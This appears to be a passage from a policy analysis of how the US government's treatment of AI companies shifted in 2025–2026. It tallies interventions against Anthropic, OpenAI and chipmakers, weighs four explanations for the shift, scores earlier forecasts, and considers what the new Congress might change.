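| 30 June 2026 | Commerce Department lifts the controls on Anthropic | 0 | −1 | It may reimpose them |
| By 8 July 2026 | Officials clear GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | 0 | −1 | Ends the limits on OpenAI |
| 3 August 2026 | White House finishes its review framework | 0 | 0 | Voluntary on paper |
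| 28 September 2026 | Final GSA contract clause | 0 | 0 | Binds only firms that sell under it |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | 0 | 0 | Promises |
| 30 September 2026 | FTC discloses an investigation of AI companies | 0 | 0 | Several firms, under an existing law |
| 23 November 2026 | Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang after government input | 0 | +1 (chipmaker) | Trump says he "made the deal" |
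| 3 December 2026 | Officials and the Accord's signatories agree on dates | 0 | 0 | Promises |
| Total | | −1 | +1 for developers, +3 for chipmakers | |

Federal rules have remained light-touch. Trump removed the one major duty on his first day and has not replaced it. But the light-touch treatment of individual companies ended in August 2025 for chipmakers and in February 2026 for developers.

The totals are crude because a 13-day delay for OpenAI counts as much as Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work, which is still in force. They also exclude any demands that nobody has made public. The table omits the government's reported approval of early users in July because the White House denies approving releases.

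Trump's deregulation was also less forceful than it sounded. By March 2026, his task force on state AI laws had filed no lawsuits, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026).

### Why analysts disagreed

Observers reached opposite conclusions about the June order on model reviews. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw "a fundamental shift" from a hands-off approach. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought opponents of regulation had won. In its *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams pointed out that most big developers had already agreed to let the government test their models, so the order might change little in practice.

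CSIS was right about the order itself, but the order was a poor guide to how officials would treat particular companies, as their treatment of Anthropic showed ten days after Trump signed it. On 18 June, Axios more accurately described a "shadow AI policy" of company-specific interventions with few published standards.

By late June a senior AI executive was complaining of "a de facto European-style licensing regime", according to The Next Web. Executives also said that Trump's improvised oversight did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. They had an interest in saying so, but Biden's reporting requirement had never kept a model off the market.

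### Four explanations for the change

Many observers think Anthropic's Mythos Preview frightened the government into acting. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, who wanted the light-touch policy to continue, argued this in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The timing fits this explanation of the model reviews well, since new testing agreements followed within a month of Mythos. But the Nvidia and Intel deals and Hegseth's ultimatum came before Mythos, so it can't explain them.

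Londono also expected harsher regulation as models improved, but so far that hasn't happened. Nobody has reported restrictions on OpenAI's Astra as strict as those on the less dangerous Sol. Officials may have needed fewer emergency measures once they had a review process. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that officials had already used this process for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

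Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute blamed a personal conflict, saying in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". Hostility best explains why Trump told agencies with no military role to drop Claude, but it doesn't explain why officials held back OpenAI's Sol, or why they restored Anthropic's models within three weeks and bought more of its services that autumn.

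The midterm elections gave Trump a reason to look tougher. Polls showed that Americans overwhelmingly wanted federal regulation even if it slowed innovation, according to CSIS, and he signed the Accord five weeks before the vote. But he introduced no such regulation. The harshest acts grew out of a contract dispute and a security warning from Amazon's chief executive, neither of which had much to do with voters. A month after the election, officials were still pressing the Accord's signatories for dates.

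The last possibility is that Trump preferred case-by-case power from the start. In January 2026, before the break with Anthropic, *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2026) quoted the scholar Alondra Nelson's view that his approach was "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement". She meant that he was governing AI through trade restrictions, industrial policy and similar tools. The August 2025 deals support her view.

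Later remarks by Trump and his officials do too. On 2 July 2026 Trump said that AI needed some guardrails but as little interference as possible, and that the government would quickly stop any bad actor it saw, as it recently had. *从自由放任到提前审查，美国政府对AI监管态度缘何U型转变？* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report, carried the remark. In October Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and regulate on that basis.

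This explanation fits the timing poorly, because officials did not intervene in model releases for about fifteen months before Mythos. It is also hard to disprove, since every president makes some decisions case by case. A president who wanted only discretion would also have had little reason to sign an order that disclaims licensing.

Some combination of these explanations is more convincing than any one alone. A preference for discretion explains why intervention took the form of deals and private orders, while Mythos explains why officials turned to model releases when they did. Hostility to Anthropic made the February measures broader than a contract dispute required. Voters explain the least. More than one explanation can apply to the same official. Emil Michael led the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, yet Curi places him among those most wary of new regulation.

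Memos from before April 2026 would help test this account. If officials were already planning to control releases, Mythos mattered less than it seems.

### How the forecasts did

| Forecast or promise | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz: Trump is the right choice for start-ups | Too vague to score | He named no result that would prove him wrong |
| Vance: no excessive regulation | Kept for federal rules | No new binding duty on all frontier developers |
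| AI Now Institute: firms will avoid regulatory friction | Half right | They avoided federal rules but not individual orders |
| AI Now Institute: officials will want firms to serve the state | Right, but loosely worded | Hegseth's demands in 2026 |
| Aschenbrenner: a frightening demonstration changes the mood around 2026 or 2027 | Right | Mythos, April 2026 |
| Aschenbrenner: a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open | No project so far |
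| *AI 2027*: Pentagon contracts grow, then a lab withholds a model | Right about the events, too late on the dates | July 2025 and April 2026 |
| Alexander: hacking causes the first alarm | Right | Mythos, April 2026 |
| Cheng and Katzke: officials pull one lever after another | Right, but very broad | Exclusion, export controls, limits on a launch |

Andreessen and Horowitz wanted officials to stop using intimidation and threats, but two years later companies were afraid even to ask the White House for clarity. The harshest treatment, however, fell on large laboratories rather than the start-ups Andreessen and Horowitz were defending.

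FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by forecasters who had worked on the scenario's timelines, describes many of the parallels as unnerving. Government involvement came faster than in the scenario, with the big Pentagon contracts more than a year early and the withheld model about nine months early. But some of FutureSearch's comparisons are loose. In the scenario, individual "AI safety sympathizers" lose influence inside the laboratory, which is quite different from the Pentagon excluding a whole company over two contract terms. Chinese theft of a leading model also brings OpenBrain under tighter control in the scenario, but no such theft has become public.

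Aschenbrenner's main prediction still has time to come true, and *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) marks it as unresolved. The scorecard marks his claim that open models would fade as wrong, because Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leading models. That weakens his case for a secret national project, since restricting access to an American model achieves less if a rival can soon download a similar one. Alexander also expected governments to restrict open models once AI became good at hacking, but the White House exempted them from its review.

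Cheng and Katzke were the most accurate, though they listed thirteen sets of levers, so some were almost bound to match events. Their riskier prediction was that the US government would not slow American AI without an international agreement that included China. This was slightly wrong, because in June officials delayed two companies' models with no such agreement in place, though the delays lasted under three weeks and affected releases more than research.

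### What the new Congress could change

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects the new Democratic Congress to begin inquiries early in 2027 and advises AI companies to review their past dealings with the government now. Some officials might hesitate to make a threat by phone if they expected to have to explain it at a hearing.

WilmerHale also advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. If companies take that advice, the administration may find it harder to get promises like those in the Accord.

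Democrats' best chance of getting binding rules past Trump's veto may be to attach limits to laws he needs, such as a budget or an extension of the Defense Production Act. He would then have to accept the limits or give up the money or powers those laws would provide.
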